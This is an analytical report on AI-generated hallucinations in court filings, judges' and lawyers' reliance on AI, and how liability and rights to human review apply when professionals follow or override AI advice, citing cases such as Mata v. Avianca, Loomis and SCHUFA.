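Lawyers who cited invented cases early on often told the court that they hadn't known AI could make things up, or that they had mistaken it for a curated database like Westlaw, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). These excuses have become weaker since 2024, when several bar associations told lawyers to learn the limits of these tools before using them. Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language, thinks citing an invented case now suggests abdication of responsibility more than carelessness.

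Lack of time is another likely reason. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers were easy to check, and a single citation is easy to check. But a brief may cite dozens of cases, and reading them all can use up the time that AI saved. Williams (2026) discusses this problem as the "verification-value paradox" in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI.

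### From one brief to more than 2,000 decisions

In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,398 by early May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

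The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. These 1,390 cases leave 944 in the database from before 2026, over 200 more than it held at the end of 2025. Charlotin must have found many older cases late, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too, and some of the decline may disappear.

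Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Courts treat the two groups differently. Of 50 decisions in the database from late April and early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves, none of whom received a monetary penalty and 13 of whom got only a warning. But they could still lose the argument. An Iowa appeals court, for example, treated a litigant's points as waived because no valid authority supported them.

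Another 18 of the 50 decisions concerned lawyers, and the database lists a monetary penalty for nine of those decisions. The penalties ranged from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. Courts also struck out briefs, ordered training and referred lawyers to the bar.

Penalties can be much harsher. Heise's *AI hallucinations in court* reports that an Oregon lawyer had to pay more than $100,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed case-terminating sanctions as well as a payment. Ending the case also punishes the client, who probably did not know that the lawyer's research came from a chatbot.

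AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that lawyers and litigants whose filings contained hallucinations had mostly used chatbots. For three of the 18 lawyers, though, the database lists a specialist legal product from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. These products search real legal documents before they answer, which reduces errors but doesn't prevent them. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites research in which tools from Lexis and Westlaw gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Lawyers therefore have some reason to trust a familiar legal brand more than ChatGPT, but they still have to check its answers.

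### Why the count isn't an error rate

Charlotin's database counts only failures that a court noticed and wrote about. It leaves out invented cases that nobody spotted or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge mentioned them, as well as bad advice that never reached a court.

Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs with invented cases and courts notice 300 of them. If courts then start checking every citation against a database and notice 600, the count of detected briefs doubles even though lawyers are no more careless. The count could also fall because judges got tired of writing about the problem.

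*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented hallucinations with roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023, or about one per 42,000 cases. This ratio isn't an error rate and is little help in estimating the risk of using AI, because nobody knows how many of those cases involved AI research or how many hallucinations went unnoticed.

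Use of AI in court papers has grown. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but a rise that large is probably real. If AI use is still growing while new cases involving invented citations are falling, lawyers and litigants are probably citing fewer invented cases per AI-assisted brief.

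Trackers can also overcount AI incidents. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a section of a brief, and the brief's author denied using generative AI to write that section. The court didn't determine where the fictitious cases came from. A tracker run by the firm Axis Intelligence still listed the matter as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

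### Mistakes that a lookup can't catch

A brief can still be full of errors after a lawyer has confirmed that every case it cites exists. Hicks, whose organisation offers a free citation checker, describes what would catch each kind of mistake.

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Looking up the citation |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
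| A real case that a later court overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| A concession or omission that hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

These subtler mistakes may now be the bigger problem. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Some errors concern the facts of a case instead. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A lawyer could catch that error only by checking the trial record.

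Even a lawyer who knows that a brief contains errors may correct only the obvious ones. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents pointed out invented quotations in an AI-revised brief. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but had only removed the quotation marks and left in the false descriptions of the cases.

Software can catch some errors in legal briefs. Williams describes a test by Liu and colleagues in which AI systems looked for errors that researchers had inserted into briefs. The systems reliably found non-existent cases, but not misrepresentations of what a real case said. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A lawyer who gets that many false alarms may start to ignore them, like a doctor who gets too many sepsis alerts.

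Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. If an LLM leaves out a decision that binds the court, nothing in the brief shows that it is missing, and Williams notes that a lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Radiologists face the same problem when a program fails to flag a cancer.

### Judges who use AI

In October 2025, two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft faulty court orders. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, according to Particle News' *Judges Acknowledge AI-Driven Errors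 in Court Orders After Grassley Inquiry*.

Both judges said that the drafts had skipped their usual review. They deferred to staff who had deferred to software, and they may never have known that AI was involved. Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* reports that Wingate now requires a second person to review each draft, and also requires a printout of every case the draft cites. Neals banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI. The printouts are a sensible precaution because someone has to find each case to print it, but they don't guarantee that anyone reads it.

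Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, provide the best evidence on how many judges use AI. In December 2025 they surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) gives the results:

- 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly.
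- 30% used AI for legal research and 15.5% to review documents.
- 1.8%, or about two judges, used it to draft documents that they then filed, such as orders and opinions.
- 4.5% used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions".

Judges were split on AI's potential for the courts, with 43.6% optimistic and 41.7% concerned. These figures describe their general outlook, not how far they would trust a particular AI answer. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's memo were fake.

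Judges with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and some may have understated their use of AI because they thought it looked bad. Judges may also not know what their staff do, as the two faulty orders illustrate. A quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI in their chambers, and 45.5% said court administrators had provided no training.

### Experiments on speed and quality

Experiments on legal work with AI have found clearer gains in speed than in quality. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, 59 law students completed drafting assignments. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all. In the other, 206 law students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone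 improved neither speed nor quality.

In the paper's own randomised trial, reviewers worked faster and more accurately with an AI assistant that highlighted passages in the documents and cited them. The trial concerned default judgments, which a court can give against people who don't respond when a company sues them over a debt. The paper suggests that this may be the first study of people working with AI on a legal task to find substantial gains in both speed and accuracy. The task suits AI assistance because reviewers can compare each answer with the documents in front of them.

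These results don't show how people respond when AI gives wrong answers. To measure that, researchers would need to record lawyers' own answers before showing them some wrong advice.

A trial by the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard could eventually provide evidence about practising lawyers, but it was still running in June 2025. Proof Over Precedent's *Should AI Dole Out Legal Advice to Lawyers?* (2025) describes the trial, which tests whether an AI tool called OpenJustice improves conversations between pro bono lawyers and their clients.

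### Law professors who preferred AI answers

Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked 16 American professors of contract law to write 40 questions of the kind students ask after class. The professors answered each other's questions, then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. In 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75.33% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the AI's answers and 12.06% of the professors' answers as harmful, for example because an answer might mislead a student.

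The AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from NotebookLM, a Google research tool running on the same model. In a Stanford Law School interview, *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Nyarko says that every professor preferred the AI on average. The researchers also tested newer models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, using an LLM as the judge, and the gap between AI and professors widened as the models improved. The LLM's choices had matched the professors' well on the earlier answers, but it could still have favoured a style that newer models share.

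Better writing doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers matched the AI's answers to the professors' in length and structure, and a sizeable gap remained after they allowed for features of the text. Nyarko thinks the AI's answers were often more complete, covering exceptions that the professors left out. But the professors answered in limited time and without background research, as if a student had stopped them after class, whereas a lawyer advising a client can look things up.

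The AI seems to have answered short questions about contract law better than an expert working from memory. This supports one premise of the argument for deference, that the system is right more often than the professional, but only if the professors preferred answers because they were right. Williams points out that the study measured preference, not correctness. The professors were well placed to spot errors in these answers because they all taught from the same book, but a lawyer who asks an LLM about an unfamiliar area of law is not well placed to do so.

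Nyarko's team had Claude Opus draft the founding documents for a company that was raising money from investors. The documents looked fine to Nyarko, who teaches contracts, but a colleague who specialises in such deals found them worthless. The results improved greatly after the team gave the model standard templates and a more structured process. The test was informal, but it suggests that even a legal expert can find it hard to judge AI's work outside their own specialism.

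### How far lawyers trust AI

Few independent surveys cover which tasks lawyers trust AI with. Much of the available data comes from companies that sell legal software and measures use more than trust. In the federal judges' survey, far more judges used AI for research than for drafting orders, which gives some idea of which tasks they trust it with. This is a little surprising, because LLMs have tended to do worst at research. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) found that LLMs performed about as well as a human expert on every task tested except legal research. But the judges mostly used tools connected to legal databases, and they may see research as a first step that they will check.

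Public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer, seem more sceptical. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of the defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify legal research. Their doubts had some basis. When experienced defenders gave NotebookLM relevant briefs and put 100 queries to it, 66% of its answers had problems, such as wrong references or failure to address the legal context.

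Lawyers also mark down work that they think AI produced. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated the same documents for correctness under different labels. Lawyers gave an average of 4.55 to documents labelled as human-written and 4.24 to those labelled as AI-written. The gap was twice as large among students, at 4.81 against 4.19. Yet hundreds of lawyers have cited AI-invented cases in court filings. These may be different lawyers, but a lawyer who distrusts AI in general can still accept a convincing memo when a filing is due.

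### Checking a citation and checking a diagnosis

Lawyers can check a citation far more easily than doctors can check a diagnosis, because they can look up the cited case in a database. A doctor can't look up whether a patient's chest pain comes from the heart. A biopsy or further tests may show whether the diagnosis is right, but they take time and can carry risks, and sometimes the patient recovers before anyone finds out.

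Lawyers in court also have opponents who want to find their mistakes. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which the other side's lawyer found six non-existent cases in the opening brief. The lawyer who had cited them then cited more, bringing the total to 23. Doctors have nobody with a similar incentive to check their reasoning. But opponents don't check everything lawyers do. Nobody argues the other side when a debtor fails to respond, and an opponent may not scrutinize a contract drafted by AI until a dispute breaks out years later.

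Answers to harder legal questions are more difficult to check than medical diagnoses. Researchers can usually find out whether a tumour diagnosis was right, but two good lawyers can disagree about whether an argument is sound, and a judge's rejection of it doesn't necessarily show that trying it was bad advice. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) finds that legal AI is much easier to evaluate on tasks where people can easily identify the correct answer.

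Software that sorts documents for a lawsuit is easy to check, because lawyers can read a sample and count how many relevant documents it missed. US courts have accepted such software based on these figures for over a decade. Williams thinks nothing comparable exists for generated legal writing. Studies so far measure how often particular tools fail at particular times, but not how serious the errors are or how likely lawyers are to catch them.

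Research on how often professionals follow wrong advice is much further along in medicine than in law. Experiments have measured this in radiologists, dermatologists and pathologists, while much of the research on legal work has used students and measured speed and quality. In testimony to a New York State Bar Association committee, the general counsel of a legal aid organisation drew on medical research, such as the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with doctors on Reddit, because there were no comparable legal studies.

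## Who answers for a decision made on a system's advice

Courts have readily held lawyers responsible for filing cases invented by a chatbot, because the lawyers signed the documents and could have looked the cases up. Responsibility is harder to assign when a professional makes a real judgement with a system's advice and gets it wrong.

### Cause, blame and liability

Suppose two men arrive at different hospitals with signs of a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug could save each man from disability if a clot is the cause, but could kill him if his brain is bleeding, so a radiologist first checks his scan with help from an AI program. The program flags a bleed in both scans. Dr Adams sees no bleed and overrules the alert, which was correct. Her patient gets the drug and suffers brain damage. Dr Baker accepts the alert, which was false. Her patient doesn't get the drug, and the clot leaves him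 paralysed.

Adams and Baker both helped to cause the harm, since it wouldn't have happened if they had read the scans correctly. So did others, such as the developers of the program that misled Baker. Blame depends on how carefully each person acted. If the bleed was so faint that most radiologists would have missed it, Adams may have caused the harm without being to blame. If she dismissed the alert at a glance, she was careless, and she would have been just as careless if the patient had come to no harm.

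Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. The person to blame is often liable, but a hospital can be liable for an employee's mistake even when its managers did nothing wrong, and a careless doctor who harms nobody usually owes nothing. The choice of liability rule affects what a doctor who fears a lawsuit will do.

| Who is liable | Adams (overruled a correct alert) | Baker (followed a false alert) | Safest course for the doctor |
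|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor who departs from customary practice | Safe if most radiologists would have relied on the same reading | Safe only if most would have accepted the alert | Do what colleagues do |
| A doctor who takes less than reasonable care | Safe if she looked again carefully | Safe if she checked the scan carefully | Check, and keep a record |
| A doctor who rejects an approved system's advice | Liable | Safe | Follow every alert |
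| The doctor, whenever a mistake causes harm | Liable | Liable | Follow whichever source is likely to do less harm |
| Only the hospital or the developer | Safe | Safe | No legal reason to prefer either |

AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes the argument that doctors are safest if they use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. But *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that doctors may face liability for ignoring a tool once it becomes part of standard care.

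Moving liability to the developer doesn't remove the problem either. A developer who expects more lawsuits over missed bleeds than over false alerts has a reason to make the program alert at the slightest doubt, and then more patients will suffer as Baker's patient did.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

American juries can decide whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge fictional cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analysed answers from 1,356 US adults, collected in March 2020. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment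 harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They included German doctors because German courts usually rely on independent medical experts instead of juries. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher number means a lower risk of liability.

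| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Five times higher | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Five times higher | Five times higher | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Five times higher | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In a 2020 experiment, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Participants therefore rated giving five times the standard dose on the AI's advice as more reasonable than giving the standard dose against it. Legal scholars had expected customary practice to protect doctors who ignored unusual advice, but in this experiment it protected them less than following the AI's advice did.

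By 2023 the AI's backing had an effect of only 0.42 points among Americans, about a third of its earlier size. Tacconelli and colleagues treat their results as a successful replication. The overall pattern recurred, but Americans' judgments of accepting and rejecting the unusual advice no longer differed significantly. The question's wording had changed slightly, so the smaller effect doesn't prove that the public had become less impressed by AI.

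Every story ended in harm, so the AI's advice was right only in the stories where the doctor rejected it. That is realistic for a lawsuit, but a doctor choosing a treatment also has to consider how likely harm is. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the advice will hurt the patient shouldn't follow it just because a jury might be more forgiving.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

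Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that tested a case like that of Adams. More than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. When the radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, just over 56% sided with the patient. That share fell to 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75% if the AI had found it.

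Telling participants about the AI's mistakes made them more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. One possible reason is that a bleed was probably hard to see if a system that rarely misses bleeds missed it. Bernstein thinks jurors who aren't told the error rate tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

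People's judgments also depended on whether the radiologist had looked at the scan before seeing the AI's alert. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected a correct alert. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the alert, and others that the radiologist had looked both before and after it. In the first group, 74.7% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty, compared with 52.9% in the second, although the mistake and its result were the same. The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who worked without AI.

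These results give doctors an incentive to defer to a system, especially when it raises an alarm. If Adams goes to court, the jury will know that the program was right and she was wrong. Neither radiology experiment tested someone like Baker, but the chemotherapy results suggest that a jury would be easier on her. Most false alerts also lead only to another scan and some worry, which few patients would sue over. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, warns that radiologists therefore have too much reason to agree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

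The pressure on doctors to defer may be weaker in practice. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, and real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Doctors can also protect themselves without deferring, by recording their own reading before they look at the AI's. The same order reassured patients in the German eye-clinic experiments. But it takes longer, so a hospital that bought the software to save time may not allow it.

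### Loomis and the score that mustn't decide

In medicine, courts usually consider a doctor's responsibility after someone has been hurt. Other legal rules are meant to set in advance how much of a decision a system may make. The leading American example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge mentioned the score, along with Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime, when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its formula secret and partly because the score came from data about groups of offenders, not about him.

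The court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider such a score but may not treat it as "determinative". It also held that any report containing one must include warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders, and that its accuracy needs regular checks.

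It is hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed this rule. The court accepted that the score hadn't determined the sentence, because other facts supported that sentence. The sentencing judge had also said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score. But people aren't good at knowing what influenced them, and a judge who has seen a high score can't go back and sentence the same man without having seen it.

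The rule is also unclear about close cases. If a judge is evenly torn between probation and prison, a high score that carries any weight will tip the decision toward prison. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin similarly says in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will make the minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

### SCHUFA and the score that was the decision

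Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

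A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor report on her. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it had weighted the facts behind her score, and said lenders made the actual decisions.

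The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that this finding is what made the score a decision. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap, because SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would owe the loan applicant no explanation and the bank generally couldn't provide one.

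The Wisconsin court relied largely on the judge's stated reasons, whereas the CJEU relied on what banks did in practice. The European approach is harder to evade, but a doctor may agree with a program almost every time because both are usually right. To show that she draws strongly on it, a court would need to know what she would have decided without it. The CJEU also didn't say how often a person must depart from a score to make the decision their own.

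### Rules for the human who oversees the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and disregard or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. High-risk systems include software that helps judges research or apply the law.

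These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the later date.

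Awareness alone may not help much, since planted errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan who had trained to question AI. A hospital could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a system that is easy to override, even if its doctors never override it.

Some American states reserve particular decisions for professionals. Since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional in California may deny or delay care as medically unnecessary, although health insurers can use software in the review. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions, but therapists may use it for administrative work. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 also specifies how the professional must review a claim. Before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually, use independent medical judgement and not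 rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

### Utah's automated prescriptions

Utah, by contrast, began a trial in January 2026 in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. The trial covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days (Utah Department of Commerce, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

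The trial has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, as the department told the state's worried medical board in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The aim is for the system to later renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one first. Clinicians who oversee medical licensing in Utah say the trial blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

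Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, it would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. Some of those disagreements may reflect only a doctor's preference, but others could involve dangerous renewals. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, so the independent review the state has begun will be better evidence.

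Prescription renewals are a sensible place to try automated approval, since a doctor already chose the drug and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out. But without a doctor's approval of each renewal, no doctor can answer for it in the usual way, so the company and the state that gave it permission would have to answer for mistakes, including those a doctor would have caught.

### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

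Supporters of a right to a human decision can give several reasons for it. A human can respond to a fact that nobody thought to build into the system, such as Meehl's broken leg or the injured child in the speeding driver's car. Some people, like Waldron, think respect requires a human to consider your side of the story. A human can also be held to account in ways that software can't, because a judge can feel shame, lose an election or have to explain a ruling to the person it harms.

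In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to have a human rather than a machine make a decision. He considers whether accuracy, the chance to take part and receive reasons, individual treatment, or wider harms to society could justify such a right, and concludes that none does in general. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", roughly, one from a system whose errors have been measured and kept within acceptable limits.

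The bail research by Angelova and colleagues supports Huq on accuracy. Most of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a defendant who insisted on a human decision would often have received a worse one. Human judges can also fail to explain their reasons clearly, and a three-minute eviction hearing gives a tenant little chance to take part.

His alternative works best where outcomes show whether the system was right, as they partly do for missed court dates. It offers much less to someone facing a prison sentence. It also requires someone to measure those outcomes, and few of the British legal tools Sargeant mapped had any public evaluation.

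### The reviewer who almost never disagrees

A reviewer who approves 995 of every 1,000 recommendations is a problem for both positions. Such a reviewer satisfies a law that guarantees a human decision, and may well satisfy the public too, since even minimal review makes a process seem fair. But if the reviewer barely reads the files, nobody has considered the unusual fact or listened to the affected person's side. The reviewer may still be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

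A high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is careless. A reviewer who approves 995 of 1,000 recommendations could have caught every mistake if the system was wrong in five cases, but missed at least 95 if it was wrong in 100. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court quoted the state corrections department's expectation that staff would disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases, and Utah's doctors disagreed with 9% of recommended renewals. A reviewer who disagrees far less often deserves a closer look, but a quota would be a mistake because reviewers would meet it by overriding good recommendations.

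A better check is to slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' files, or to have reviewers record their own decisions on a sample of files before they see the system's. If a reviewer catches nothing, Huq's view implies that the institution should drop the review and spend the money on testing the system. Keeping the review would give the false impression that it protects people.

People can still review contested decisions if routine review is dropped. Someone the decision went against often has information that the system lacked, and the GDPR's right to human intervention lets them bring it to a person who can change the result. A reviewer who hears 20 contested cases properly may do more good than one who signs 1,000 files. A right to object only helps people who know they have it and are well enough to use it, so a hospital could reasonably drop routine review for repeat prescriptions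 and keep it for patients in intensive care.

Where routine review remains, responsibility for it shouldn't rest only with the reviewer. A doctor who has to approve 200 prescription renewals an hour has 18 seconds for each. If a renewal harms a patient, the manager who set that pace is more responsible than the doctor.
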